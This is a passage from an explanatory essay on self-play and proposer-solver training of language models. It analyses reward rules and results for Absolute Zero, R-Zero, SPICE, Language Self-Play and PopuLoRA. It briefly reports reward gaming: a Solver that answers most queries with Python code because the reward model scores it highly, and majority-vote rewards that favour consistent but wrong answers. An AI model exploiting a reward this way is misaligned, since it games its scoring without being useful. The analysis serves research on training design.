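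Suppose three successive versions have ratings of 0, 1 and 2, and a cycle of size c helps version 2 against version 1, version 3 against version 2, and version 1 against version 3. Version 3's margin over version 1 is 2 − c. If c is 0.5, version 3 wins by 1.5, and beating the previous version is real progress. If c is 3, versions 2 and 3 each beat their predecessor by 4, but version 3 loses to version 1 by 1. Self-play relies on the cyclic part being small enough to ignore.

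In the Elo rating system, commonly used in chess and Go, the chance of winning depends only on the gap between the players' ratings. This assumption works well in both games. Under this model, a fixed opponent soon becomes much less useful as the learner improves. If P is the learner's chance of winning, the learning signal is proportional to P(1 − P), so it is about 25 times weaker when the learner wins 99% of its games than when it wins half. Self-play keeps P near one half because the opponent improves along with the learner.

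Balduzzi and colleagues also tested games in which players divide limited resources between several contests, where cycles matter a lot. Self-play did much worse in these games than methods that kept earlier agents and trained each new one against an equilibrium mixture of them. Cycles do not make a game more competitive, because both parts of Balduzzi and colleagues' decomposition are zero-sum. The players' interests are completely opposed even where self-play makes steady progress.

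### The same procedure without a contest

In self-play, the other player is the model itself, and the payoffs can be anything. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used self-play to train language models on one negotiation game, Deal or No Deal, under three different objectives. Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls), and each has private values for them. After exchanging messages, the players separately submit the items they expect to receive, and they score only if the two proposals are compatible.

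If the players' items are worth X and Y, Liao and colleagues set their rewards to

R₁ = X + λY and R₂ = Y + λX.

With λ = 1, both players receive the combined value, so the game is cooperative. With λ = 0, each is rewarded only for its own items, but they still have to agree, so the motives are mixed. With λ = −1, the rewards are X − Y and Y − X, so the game is zero-sum. In the earlier split of payoffs, the shared part is (1 + λ)(X + Y)/2 and the opposed part is ±(1 − λ)(X − Y)/2, so lowering λ from 1 to −1 takes the same game from purely shared payoffs to purely opposed ones. The puzzle about joint returns disappears for any λ above −1, because the two copies can raise their total by reaching better agreements.

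The training procedure was almost the same in each case. Two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that GPT-4 had already surpassed, played 500 games per round. The researchers kept the dialogues with above-average scores, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated this for up to ten rounds. They then had people play the cooperative and mixed versions with the models.

| | Cooperative (λ = 1) | Mixed (λ = 0) |
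|---|---|---|
| Average score with its own copy | 0.7 → 12.1 | 0.4 → 5.8 |
| Average score with people | 4.6 → 11.6 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Games with its own copy that ended in agreement | 6.8% → 91.0% | 6.8% → 96.4% |

The highest possible average score when a model played a copy of itself was 15 in the cooperative game and 7.5 in the mixed one. Scores rose a lot, but the models mostly learned to follow the rules and complete a deal. In the mixed game with people, more training no longer went with higher scores once the researchers left out games that ended without an agreement, so there was little sign of better bargaining.

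The zero-sum version failed. The model's scores against a copy of itself averaged zero by definition, so the researchers tested each round's model in 100 games against GPT-4 and found no improvement. In preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended without an agreement. The model had learned to submit the items that the *other* player should receive. Two copies that both do this still submit matching proposals, but it prevents a deal with anyone else.

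This result is weak evidence about whether competition suits self-play. Either player can avoid a loss by submitting a proposal that doesn't match, which gives both players zero. If both play well, neither can expect more than zero, so there was little to gain by learning to negotiate. Because few games had a positive score, the researchers also kept zero-scoring games that ended in agreement. The training therefore favoured agreement for its own sake, which the zero-sum rewards do not.

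Liu and colleagues later showed that language models can learn from zero-sum self-play, even when one of the games is a negotiation. After training on tic-tac-toe, a small version of poker and a simple negotiation game, their models played games better than before. Liu and colleagues used different models from Liao and colleagues, and trained them using policy gradients with a separate baseline for each role instead of copying successful dialogues, so the source of the improvement is uncertain.

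Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. All players share one score, so self-play in Hanabi involves no competition. Copies of a policy can develop private conventions, such as using a hint about colour to mean "play your oldest card". Such a convention works between copies but may confuse a partner who has learned a different one. Liao and colleagues note that policies from self-play in Hanabi often fail to generalise. Their own models did better with people, and they suggest that ten rounds of self-play may have been too few for the models to overfit to their own play. However, scores with people in their cooperative game began to fall before the tenth round.

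The difference between Hanabi and chess follows from a property of equilibria. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy from one equilibrium is also a best reply to the opponent's strategy from any other. A player can therefore learn an equilibrium strategy alone and use it safely against a stranger. Common-interest games lack this guarantee, although a partner's habits matter most in them. Two players who have learned different equilibria may fail completely, like two people who go to different meeting places because each agreed on one with a copy of themselves.

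### Two results, one set of weights

Chess self-play is strictly competitive in its payoffs. Each side can change the other's result, and one gains what the other loses. AlphaZero's search chooses each side's moves for that side's benefit, and the update rewards each side for its own result while ignoring the harm to the other. If the learner gave both sides' results equal weight, they would cancel out and no move would be better than any other. The trained policy can also compete in the ordinary sense, as AlphaZero did against Stockfish.

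However, the loss leaves no separate party worse off. The defeat in the rock-paper-scissors example changed the same scores as the victory, and the policy learned from both. Similarly, a person who plays both sides of a chessboard to study a position doesn't lose when White does.

The choice of opponent changes this only slightly. A frozen earlier copy learns nothing from its games and has no future rewards to lose. In AlphaGo Zero, a successful new version replaced the previous best version, but it had learned from that version's games. Two separate networks learning at the same time would be different, since one could improve while the other remained weak.

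Whether chess self-play counts as competitive therefore depends on why a developer wants to avoid competitive training. It should count if the concern is that models will pick up habits of defeating others, because the update reinforces moves that beat the other side, even when the same model plays both sides. But it involves no rivalry between systems with separate interests, if that is the concern. A ban on everything called "self-play" would also cover the cooperative version of Deal or No Deal, where the rewards give neither player any reason to beat the other.

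## Does a model that writes problems compete with the one that solves them?

In chess self-play, both sides play the same game for opposite results, but when one model writes problems and another solves them, developers choose a separate reward for each. The solver is almost always rewarded for correct answers, so whether the two compete depends on how the proposer is rewarded. Under a few rules, the proposer gains whenever the solver fails. Most rules used with language models are mixed. The proposer gains when the solver does worse on easy tasks, but both gain when the solver does better on hard ones.

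### Alice and Bob

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues trained two policies, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling one simulated agent. Alice sets each task by carrying it out. In a maze with a light switch and a door, for instance, Alice might turn off the light and then stop. In one version, Bob then has to return the maze to its original state, which requires an environment where the agent can undo its changes. In the other, the program resets the maze and Bob has to repeat what Alice did, so the task always has at least one solution. This training is meant to prepare Bob for some other task, such as reaching a flag, where rewards are rare. Practice with Alice uses no episodes of that other task, and Bob then needs fewer of them to learn it.

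Both rewards depend on time:

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A) and R_B = −γ t_B.

Here t_A is the number of steps Alice takes before stopping, t_B is the number Bob takes, and γ is a positive scaling factor. Suppose γ is 1. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob takes 12, Alice earns 7 and Bob earns −12, a total of −5. If Bob manages the same task in 10 steps, Alice earns 5 and Bob earns −10, and the total is still −5. Whenever Bob is slower than Alice,

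R_A + R_B = γ(t_B − t_A) − γ t_B = −γ t_A.

Each step that Bob saves therefore raises his reward by γ and lowers Alice's by the same amount, so their rewards add up to a penalty for Alice's own effort. Once Bob is as fast as Alice, her reward is zero, and any further speed raises Bob's reward without lowering hers.

Because of the charge, Alice does best with the shortest tasks that Bob cannot yet do, which are only just beyond his ability. Bob also benefits from short tasks, so their interests are not completely opposed. Suppose another task takes Alice 15 steps and Bob 20. Alice earns 5 on it and Bob −20, so both would rather have the first task, which gave them 7 and −12.

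However, this penalty doesn't affect how Bob should play, because Alice has already stopped when Bob starts, so he cannot influence t_A. Adding γ t_A to Bob's reward would not change his incentives, and it would make the two rewards sum to zero whenever he is slower than Alice. By the test for strategic equivalence, the game is therefore zero-sum in effect in those cases, like matching pennies with bonuses.

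Sukhbaatar and colleagues also described the equilibrium of this game. Their argument covers environments with finitely many states and predictable moves, where each policy is a table with a separate entry for every situation. In equilibrium, Alice earns nothing. If she earned something on a task, Bob would have to be slower than her on it, and he could do better by taking a faster route. It follows that Bob can get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps. If he were slower than necessary on some task, Alice could earn something by setting that task by the fastest route.

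If this contest reaches an equilibrium, the setter has nothing left to gain and the solver is fully competent. The argument does not prove that training reaches an equilibrium, and it applies to tabular policies rather than neural networks. Another research group argued that the scheme is inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that this criticism assumes a sudden jump in the solver's policy, which they considered unlikely in practice.

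### An opponent that supplies the solution

In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) applied the idea to a simulated robot arm. Alice moves objects around a table for a fixed number of steps, and the resulting arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Bob starts from the original arrangement and tries to reproduce Alice's. Alice sets up to five goals in an episode. Bob's trained policy could also do tasks that never appeared in training, such as stacking blocks.

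Alice's turn has a fixed length, so there is no time penalty. Alice gets 5 points if Bob fails and none if Bob succeeds. Alice also gets 1 point for setting a valid goal and loses 3 for leaving objects outside the permitted area. Bob gets 1 point for each object in the right place, loses it if the object moves away, and gets another 5 when all the objects are in place.

With a single object and a valid goal inside the area, Alice earns 6 and Bob earns 0 if Bob fails. If he succeeds, Alice earns 1 and Bob earns 6. The game is strictly competitive because the result that is better for one is worse for the other, even though their rewards add up to 6 in one case and 7 in the other. With several objects, Bob can also earn something by placing only some of them correctly, which doesn't reduce Alice's reward.

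Yet Alice's victories also help to train Bob. When Bob fails to reach a goal, Bob learns to imitate the actions Alice used to reach it. Plappert and colleagues leave out the goals that Bob achieved, because Alice may have reached them by accident and by a poor route. Neither agent earns a reward for the imitation, so their rewards are still competitive, but each win for Alice makes Bob less likely to fail at the same goal again.

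Plappert and colleagues contrast their scheme with hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one policy also sets goals for another but is rewarded when the pair completes an overall task. The goal-setter therefore sets goals that help with that task. Both schemes divide the work in the same way, and only the reward makes Plappert and colleagues' scheme competitive.

### Absolute Zero step by step

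A language model can write a problem that it cannot solve, or that has no solution. Absolute Zero, a system in which one model writes and solves code puzzles, therefore uses a Python interpreter to check each puzzle.

1. **Propose.** The model receives a task type and several of its earlier puzzles, with an instruction to write something different. In the main experiments the first example was a program that returns its input unchanged.
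2. **Check.** The interpreter runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, return nothing, use packages that could harm the system, or give different outputs on two runs. Valid puzzles go into a store, together with their outputs.
3. **Solve.** The model sees part of the puzzle and has to supply the rest, and the interpreter checks its answer.
4. **Update.** Both the proposals and the solutions earn rewards, and training adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely.

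There are three task types, each named after a kind of reasoning. In deduction, the solver sees a program and an input and predicts the output. In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find any input that produces that output. The program in the earlier puzzle sorts a list and keeps every second item, so the output 1 and 5 could come from the list 1, 3, 5 or from 5, 2, 9, 1. In induction, the proposer takes a program from the store and writes new inputs and a short description. The solver sees the description and half of the inputs with their outputs, and has to write a program that also works on the other half, so it cannot succeed by memorising the examples.

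The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its average reward is the solve rate, p. The proposer earns 1 − p, except that it earns 0 if p is 0 or 1. The exception at p = 1 changes nothing, because 1 − p is already zero there. For any task that the solver sometimes solves, the two rewards add up to

(1 − p) + p = 1.

For a task that the solver never solves, both earn 0. The game is therefore constant-sum, except that both lose out on impossible tasks.

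Zhao and colleagues intended this rule to favour tasks of moderate difficulty. As written, it gives the proposer 0.5 for a task with a 50% solve rate and 0.99 for one with a 1% solve rate, so it most favours tasks that the solver solves only rarely.

The full reward also includes penalties. A wrong answer in the right format receives −0.5, and a response with formatting errors receives −1. If the solver makes no formatting errors, its average reward is p − 0.5(1 − p), or 1.5p − 0.5. Adding the proposer's 1 − p gives 0.5 + 0.5p, so the total is no longer constant. The conflict remains, though, because on any task with some successes, the solver's reward still rises with p while the proposer's falls.

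Zhao and colleagues define the training objective as the proposer's reward plus the solver's reward multiplied by a weight, λ. If λ is 1 and there are no penalties, this sum equals 1 for every solvable task, however well the solver does, so maximising it would not train the model to improve. As in chess self-play, the update therefore credits each response only with the reward for its own role. It uses a separate baseline for each of the six combinations of role and task type.

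### How the number of attempts changes the game

As with the bug-planting role described earlier, the proposer's average reward depends on how many attempts training uses to estimate the solve rate. Suppose that the solver makes n attempts and k of them succeed. The proposer earns 1 − k/n if k is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Without the exception for k = 0, its average reward would be 1 − p. The exception takes away a reward of 1 whenever every attempt fails, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The proposer's average reward is therefore

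(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n.

With eight attempts, for example, this gives:

| True solve rate | 2% | 10% | 26% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's average reward | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The proposer's reward peaks when the solver succeeds on about 26% of attempts. Above that rate, an improvement in the solver lowers the proposer's reward, but below it both gain, because a better solver is less likely to fail every attempt. If the solve rate on a task rose from 2% to 10%, for example, the proposer's reward would more than triple.

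The position of the peak depends on the number of attempts:

| Attempts per task | Solve rate at which the proposer earns most |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 8 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 6% |

With two attempts, the formula reduces to p(1 − p), the symmetrical reward that makes the roles cooperative when p is below one half and competitive when it is above. With very many attempts, the roles are competitive over almost the whole range of p. Developers usually choose the number of attempts to save computation, but under this rule the choice also determines how much the proposer and solver compete.

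### Rewards that peak at one half

Other systems target a middling solve rate directly. In R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, designed for mathematics, the proposer and solver start as two copies of the same base model. The proposer, called the Challenger, trains while the Solver stays fixed, and then the Solver trains on the Challenger's questions. The Challenger's reward for a question is

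1 − 2|p − ½|.

This reward is 1 at a solve rate of one half and 0.2 at either 10% or 90%. The Challenger loses part of the reward if many questions in a batch are alike. For instance, if a quarter of the batch forms one cluster of similar questions, the reward for each question in that cluster falls by 0.25, but never below zero.

Absolute Zero uses an interpreter to produce the right answers. R-Zero instead asks the Solver each question ten times and treats the most common answer as correct. The p in the formula is the share of answers that match it. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, but the Solver answers 12 seven times and 15 three times. The Challenger earns 0.6. The question then enters the Solver's training set, which takes questions with three to seven matching answers, and 12 is recorded as the right answer. During training, the Solver earns 1 for answering 12 and 0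 for answering 15, even though 15 is correct.

The two roles therefore have opposed interests in the Solver's consistency, which is not the same as its accuracy. Huang and colleagues compared the Solver's majority answers with those of GPT-4o, which they assumed were always right. The majority answers were correct for 79% of the first round's questions, 69% of the second's and 63% of the third's. As the questions became harder, a higher reward became less reliable evidence that the Solver had answered correctly.

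Majority voting also affects when the Challenger and Solver are in conflict. If a question has only two possible answers, the more common one must have at least half the votes, so the Challenger's reward can only fall as the Solver becomes more consistent. The two roles are therefore always opposed on yes-or-no questions. When a question has many possible answers, the most common one can have less than half the votes, and in that range both roles gain as the Solver becomes more consistent.

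*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, a system that keeps the same reward but shows the Challenger up to five human-written examples to stop its questions from becoming less sensible. The examples change which questions the Challenger is likely to write, but not how the Solver's improvement affects the Challenger's reward.

SPICE obtains its answers from documents instead. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, have one model read a passage and write a question whose answer is in the text. The same model, in the role of Reasoner, then has to answer without seeing the passage. For a valid question, the Challenger's reward is

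exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02), where v = p(1 − p).

The quantity v is the variance of the Reasoner's results, which is largest, at 0.25, when half of the answers are right. The reward is 1 at that point and falls to about 0.28 at a solve rate of 10% or 90%. Unlike R-Zero's reward, which comes to a sharp point, this one is nearly flat at the top, staying above 0.92 between solve rates of 30% and 70%. Within that range, the Challenger has little to gain or lose from the Reasoner's performance.

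The table below compares these rules with the one for software repair, in which one role plants bugs and the other fixes them. The figures for Absolute Zero assume eight attempts per task. Those for R-Zero and SPICE are calculated directly from their formulas, without R-Zero's repetition penalty.

| Method | Proposer's reward for a valid task | Reward at solve rates of 10%, 50% and 90% | Both roles gain from a better solver |
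|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 1 − p, or 0 if no attempt succeeds | 0.47, 0.50, 0.10 | below about 26% |
| Software repair | falls as p rises, with a penalty if no attempt succeeds | highest at about 20% | below about 20% |
| R-Zero and R-Few | 1 − 2\|p − ½\| | 0.2, 1, 0.2 | below 50% |
| SPICE | exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02) | 0.28, 1, 0.28 | below 50% |

Liu, Jin and colleagues call the interaction in SPICE "adversarial yet symbiotic", which fits a reward that rises and then falls. To show the adversarial side, they tested successive versions of each role against a fixed version of the other. Later Challengers reduced a fixed Reasoner's solve rate from 55% to 35%, and later Reasoners raised the solve rate on a fixed Challenger's problems from 55% to 85%.

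These results show that both roles changed, but not that they competed. A tutor who sets harder exercises as a pupil improves would produce the same pattern, since last month's pupil would struggle with this month's exercises. The 35% solve rate is below the level that gives the Challenger the most reward, because the later Challengers had adapted to stronger Reasoners than the one in the test and their questions were too hard for it.

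### Language Self-Play

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* describes the clearest case of a contest between proposer and solver. Its tasks are ordinary instructions, such as a request to compare two kinds of classroom. Few have a single correct answer, so the answers are scored by a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people would prefer. One language model plays both roles, with a special prompt for the proposer, which the paper calls the Challenger.

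In the first version of the method, the Solver learns to maximise the score and the Challenger learns to minimise it. The Solver answers each query several times and learns to favour answers that score above the average for that query. The Challenger learns to favour queries whose average score is lower than the average across all queries. If three queries have average scores of 8, 5 and 2, the Challenger's advantages are −3, 0 and +3.

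The paper calls this version LSP-Zero, where "Zero" stands for zero-sum. Absolute Zero's proposer earns nothing if the solver always fails, but this Challenger earns more the worse the answers are, even if nobody could have answered well. The only restraint is a penalty on both roles for moving too far from the original model, which also stops the Challenger from writing meaningless strings of text. The two penalties do not cancel out, so the rewards do not sum exactly to zero, but apart from the penalties, one role gains what the other loses.

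In the paper's examples, the Challenger's requests became harder under this pressure. After 500 rounds of training, it asked how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using one 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it asked for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The Solver began its answers to the last two by warning that the task might be impossible.

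In some runs, play eventually degenerated into what the paper calls "adversarial nonsense". In one common pattern, the Solver answered most queries with Python code, whether or not this helped, because the reward model scored such answers highly. This failure came at least partly from the reward model, and a model trained on a fixed set of instructions can also learn to score well without being useful. The researchers used a different, more reliable reward model for their main results.

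They also added a second reward, for quality. A copy of the original model checks each exchange against seven criteria and gives a point for each one it meets. Two concern the instruction, such as whether it is clear and specific, and five concern the response. Both roles receive the resulting score. If V is the average score from the reward model and Q is the average quality score, then

Solver's reward = Q + V and Challenger's reward = Q − V.

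This splits the game into a shared part, Q, and an opposed part, V. If an improvement in the Solver's answers raises V by 1 and Q by 2, the Solver gains 3 and the Challenger gains 1. If it raises V by 2 and Q by 1, the Solver still gains 3, but the Challenger loses 1. The game is no longer zero-sum, and the roles conflict over an improvement only when it raises V more than Q. The researchers found that with the quality reward they could continue training more or less indefinitely.

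To measure the results, they compared each trained model's answers with those of the original, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on a benchmark called AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge. The original model wins a third of the time against itself, and ties another third, so a win rate above 33% is an improvement. The researchers compared self-play with GRPO training on an existing set of instructions. In a second experiment, they applied self-play to the model that GRPO had already trained. The paper, dated September 2025, gives these win rates:

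| | Starting from the original model | Starting from the GRPO-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on existing instructions | 40.9% | 40.9% (before self-play) |
| Zero-sum self-play | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality reward | 40.6% | 43.1% |

In the first experiment, self-play with the quality reward, self-play without it, and training on existing instructions all scored within one percentage point of each other. In the second, the zero-sum version made the model slightly worse, while the version with a shared reward improved it by 2.2 points. The largest gain was on open-ended conversational questions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, but performance fell on another group of questions that resemble everyday chatbot requests. These results come from one small model, so they give only modest support to the idea that a partly shared reward works better than pure conflict.

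### Contest or curriculum?

*Language Self-Play* calls even its second version "a fundamentally competitive game", in which the quality reward only keeps play on course. By contrast, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that the roles in such training loops should work together as a pipeline for producing training data, and that the loop succeeds only if the data contain more and more that the model can learn. In their slides for the ICML machine learning conference, *Position* (2026), they state under the heading "Not Real Self-Play" that such loops are not zero-sum games, have no Nash equilibrium, and are more like automatic curriculum learning.

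The first point holds for R-Zero and SPICE, and for Language Self-Play with the quality reward, but not for every method. LSP-Zero is zero-sum apart from its penalties, and Absolute Zero is constant-sum on every task that the solver sometimes solves. *Search Self-play* describes its two roles as both competing and cooperating, a description that would also fit Absolute Zero.

Liu, Qi and colleagues also provide evidence of conflict in practice. They ran Absolute Zero's method on a small model for nine rounds and recorded the average reward of each role. From the first round to the last, the rewards changed as follows:

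| Task type | Proposer's average reward | Solver's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Abduction | −0.152 → −0.458 | 0.147 → 0.941 |
| Induction | −0.781 → −0.332 | −0.296 → −0.150 |
| Deduction | −0.065 → 0.040 | −0.036 → 0.318 |

The paper's text describes the rewards as rising for all three task types, but in abduction the proposer's reward fell almost continuously as the solver's rose. By the end, the solver's reward was close to the maximum of 1, so valid abduction tasks had become too easy to earn the proposer much. The proposer failed to find harder tasks, and the two rewards therefore conflicted, as expected from the formula.

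In induction, both rewards rose. The proposer gained by learning to write working puzzles, which does not reduce the solver's reward. A valid task never earns the proposer less than zero, so its average of −0.781 in the first round means that most of its proposals were invalid and penalized. If the penalty is 1 per invalid proposal, at most 22% were valid in the first round and at least 33% in the last. In deduction, both rewards rose at first, but after the fourth round the proposer's fell from 0.124 to 0.040 while the solver's rose from 0.217 to 0.318.

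Liu, Qi and colleagues consider the possibility that such shifts are a "zero-sum reward redistribution" between the roles, which they treat as a sign that the loop has stopped producing anything worth learning. That claim is about whether training is productive, and a game can be both competitive and productive, as chess self-play is.

The slides give no argument for the second point, that there is no Nash equilibrium, and Alice and Bob are a counterexample. In the version where Bob has to repeat what Alice did, if Bob always takes the fastest route, Alice earns zero whatever task it sets, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Absolute Zero also has an equilibrium if there are finitely many tasks and the solver can adjust its answer to each one separately. In that equilibrium, the solver does as well as possible on every task and the proposer sets the tasks that earn it the most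 against that solver, so again neither can gain by changing alone.

Real networks do not meet the second condition, because learning one task changes how they handle others. When one network plays both roles, neither role can change alone, which further complicates the idea of an equilibrium. It is safer to claim only that nothing guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium, or that the equilibrium will be worth reaching. In R-Zero, a Solver that gave the same answer to every question, say 7, would always agree with itself and earn the full reward, while the Challenger would earn nothing no matter what it asked. Neither could gain by changing, so this would be an equilibrium even though the Solver had learned no mathematics.

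The third point, the comparison with a curriculum, fits R-Zero and SPICE well. Huang and colleagues based their choice of reward on earlier theoretical work that gives a lower bound on how far the Solver is from the best possible policy. The bound is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the Solver's success rate, so it is highest when the Solver succeeds half the time. In their survey, Yang and colleagues likewise present the interaction between proposer and solver as a way to adjust task difficulty. LSP-Zero is harder to describe as a curriculum, since its Challenger earns the most reward from queries that nobody can answer well.

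However, a curriculum can involve some conflict. Once the Solver gets a question right more than half the time, further improvement lowers the reward R-Zero's Challenger receives for that question. Like the setter that lengthens its multiplications, the Challenger can recover by asking harder questions. Its questions did get harder over training. The first round's Solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's.

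None of these rules measures what the solver learns from a task. Zhao and colleagues generally define the proposer's reward as the expected improvement from training on the task, but 1 − p only measures how often the solver currently fails it.

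## Does it matter whether one model or two play the roles?

Absolute Zero trains one network as both proposer and solver, while R-Zero trains two. The choice does not change the reward formulas, so the two roles' rewards conflict over the same range of solve rates either way. Sharing weights can still affect how the roles learn, because every update for one role also alters the other.

### Adding up the two rewards

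Zhao and colleagues state Absolute Zero's objective as a single sum, the proposer's reward plus λ times the solver's. Without the penalties, this comes to 1 + (λ − 1)p for a solvable task, where p is the solver's success rate. When λ is 1, the total is the same at every difficulty. The easiest tasks score highest when λ is above 1 and the hardest solvable ones when it is below 1, so no value of λ favours tasks of middling difficulty. Read literally, the objective also allows no contest between proposer and solver, because one network receives the whole total.

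Training pushes the proposer towards harder tasks because it credits each role's text with only that role's reward. Suppose the proposer writes two problems, with solve rates of 25% and 75%. Its rewards are 0.75 and 0.25, so the advantages are +0.25 and −0.25, and problems like the first become more likely. If training instead credited each problem with the sum of the proposer's and solver's rewards, both would get 1. Both advantages would then be zero, and the proposer would learn nothing.

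The two roles would receive the same rewards if they were separate networks, so their incentives conflict just as much when they share one. In the training records, one role's reward was often lower when the other's was higher, so Zhao and colleagues call the relationship "mildly adversarial". But the proposer has no incentive to sabotage the solver through their shared weights, because its reward reinforces only the text of the problems it writes. Any loss of solving ability from learning to propose is a side effect.

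### PopuLoRA: four teachers and four students

*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) argues that sharing one model between the roles has serious side effects, because a model that both writes problems and determines their difficulty will "self-calibrate", settling on problems it can reliably write and solve. It instead gives the roles to separate groups of learners.

Each learner is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay frozen. Four teachers and four students share one frozen coding model with 7 billion parameters. Training repeats these steps:

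1. **Match.** Each teacher gets one student. A rating system called TrueSkill, designed for head-to-head games, estimates everyone's skill, and the program favours evenly matched pairs.
2. **Write.** Each teacher writes 72 code problems, divided equally among Absolute Zero's three types. A Python interpreter checks them.
3. **Solve.** The matched student attempts each valid problem eight times.
4. **Update.** Training applies Absolute Zero's reward rules, with the teacher as proposer and the student as solver. An invalid problem costs the teacher 1.
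5. **Replace.** Every ten steps, the program removes the lowest-rated teacher and the lowest-rated student. Their replacements are altered copies of highly rated adapters, or blends of two of them.

When two models play the roles, the teacher earns its reward from the failures of a different learner. Their interests conflict only when the solve rate is above about 26%, as in Absolute Zero with eight attempts per problem.

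Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared this population with a single adapter that played both roles, using the same base model and rewards for 200 steps. The single adapter's solve rate rose to near perfect, while its programs became simpler on all four measures the researchers tracked, including length and nesting depth. The program they picked as the most trivial example from step 100 just multiplied a number by three.

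In the population, solve rates rose and fell throughout training, and the programs became more complex. Students' answers grew to about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with about 250 for the single adapter. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe a genuine arms race, in which teachers find problems the students can't solve, the students catch up, and the teachers find harder ones. Swings in the solve rate are weak evidence of rivalry, since a tutor who sometimes set work that was too hard would also produce them. But the reward rule supports the description whenever students solve more than about a quarter of their attempts.

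The population also did better on tests not used in training. It averaged 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, compared with 17.3% for the single adapter. It scored 78.7% compared with 76.8% on HumanEval+, a set of simpler programming tasks, and averaged 38.2% compared with 34.1% over seven mathematics benchmarks.

### Why would a model settle for easy problems?

The reward rule does not favour this outcome. The proposer's reward approaches zero as the solve rate approaches 100%, so it would earn more from a harder problem that the solver sometimes failed. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe a stable point that satisfies both roles, but the proposer could earn more there by changing its behaviour.

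The penalty for invalid problems may help keep the proposer writing trivial programs. Suppose the model can write harder programs, but only 60% of them run properly, and the solver succeeds on half its attempts at the ones that run. The proposer's average reward for harder programs is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, which is lower than the zero it gets for a trivial program that always runs. And if every problem in a batch gets zero reward, the update doesn't favor any of them over the others.

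Separate teachers face the same penalty, so the penalty alone cannot explain the contrast. Sharing weights might make the problem worse by reducing the variety of what the model writes, which is usually measured as entropy. The single adapter's entropy fell close to zero, meaning it almost always made the same choices, while the teachers' did not. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, also found that entropy fell during Absolute Zero training, but less when they stopped updating the model for its work as proposer. They suggest that updates from two roles narrow a shared model's output faster. A model that rarely writes anything unusual has few chances to learn that harder problems earn more reward.

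But a single model does not always drift towards easy problems. Zhao and colleagues reported that the programs Absolute Zero proposed became more complex and varied during training. Chae and colleagues confirmed that its questions became harder, at least for one task type. They gave 800 questions from different stages of training to the same two models, which solved a smaller share of the later ones. Zhao and colleagues trained all of the model's weights, whereas the baseline for PopuLoRA trained only an adapter, with a learning rate 50 times higher. The collapse may therefore depend on the training set-up as well as on having one model in both roles.

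### Separation, numbers or replacement?

The comparison between one adapter and eight changes several things at once. The population separates the roles, has more learners, pairs them by skill and replaces the weakest. Creus Castanyer and colleagues matched the amount of computation per adapter, so the population also had eight times as many attempts and updates in total, which gave it more experience to select from. Training the population took only 1.31 times as long because the adapters shared the frozen model's calculations.

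A smaller experiment with one teacher and one student helps separate these factors, because there was no choice of partner and no stronger teacher or student to copy. The researchers also tried eight of each, but tested them after only 100 steps. The results below come from a table in the paper's appendix, with teachers' scores before students'. Some of the table's figures for the single adapter and the population of eight differ from those in the main text.

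| | LiveCodeBench | Mathematics average | Average of all ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3 | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| One adapter in both roles | 16.5 | 37.1 | 42.3 |
| One teacher, one student | 16.6, 17.3 | 39.9, 40.4 | 44.9, 45.4 |
| Four teachers, four students | 27.1, 27.4 | 39.0, 39.8 | 44.9, 45.5 |
| Eight teachers, eight students (100 steps) | 21.1, 20.9 | 36.5, 36.4 | 42.6, 42.5 |

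The pair matched the population of eight on the overall average, so separating the roles seems to account for most of the gain. The pair also avoided the collapse into easy problems, although its solve rate swung less than the population's. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also conclude that the improvement came mainly from separating the roles. However, the table gives a spread of ±3.2 points for the single adapter's overall average, which is as large as the pair's advantage. The pair also did twice as much training in total as the single adapter.

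The larger population's biggest gain was on LiveCodeBench, where it scored about ten points more than the pair. It also scored six to eight points more on Minerva, one of the mathematics benchmarks, but did worse on several others. On the nine benchmarks other than LiveCodeBench, the pair's student averaged 48.5% and the larger population's students averaged 47.5%. The paper does not report results for a population without replacement or with random matching, so the cause of the gains on LiveCodeBench and Minerva is unknown. The extra training could also explain them. Giving a single adapter eight times as many attempts, or training eight single adapters independently, would test that.

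The teachers did almost as well as the students on all of these tests, even though the teachers were rewarded only for writing problems. In the pair, the teacher improved on the original model by 6.1 points overall and the student by 6.6. Models in the two roles can therefore learn similar skills even when their rewards are opposed. Learning to write code problems seems to teach a model much of what it needs to solve them, or at least how to present a solution.

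### From two prompts to two populations

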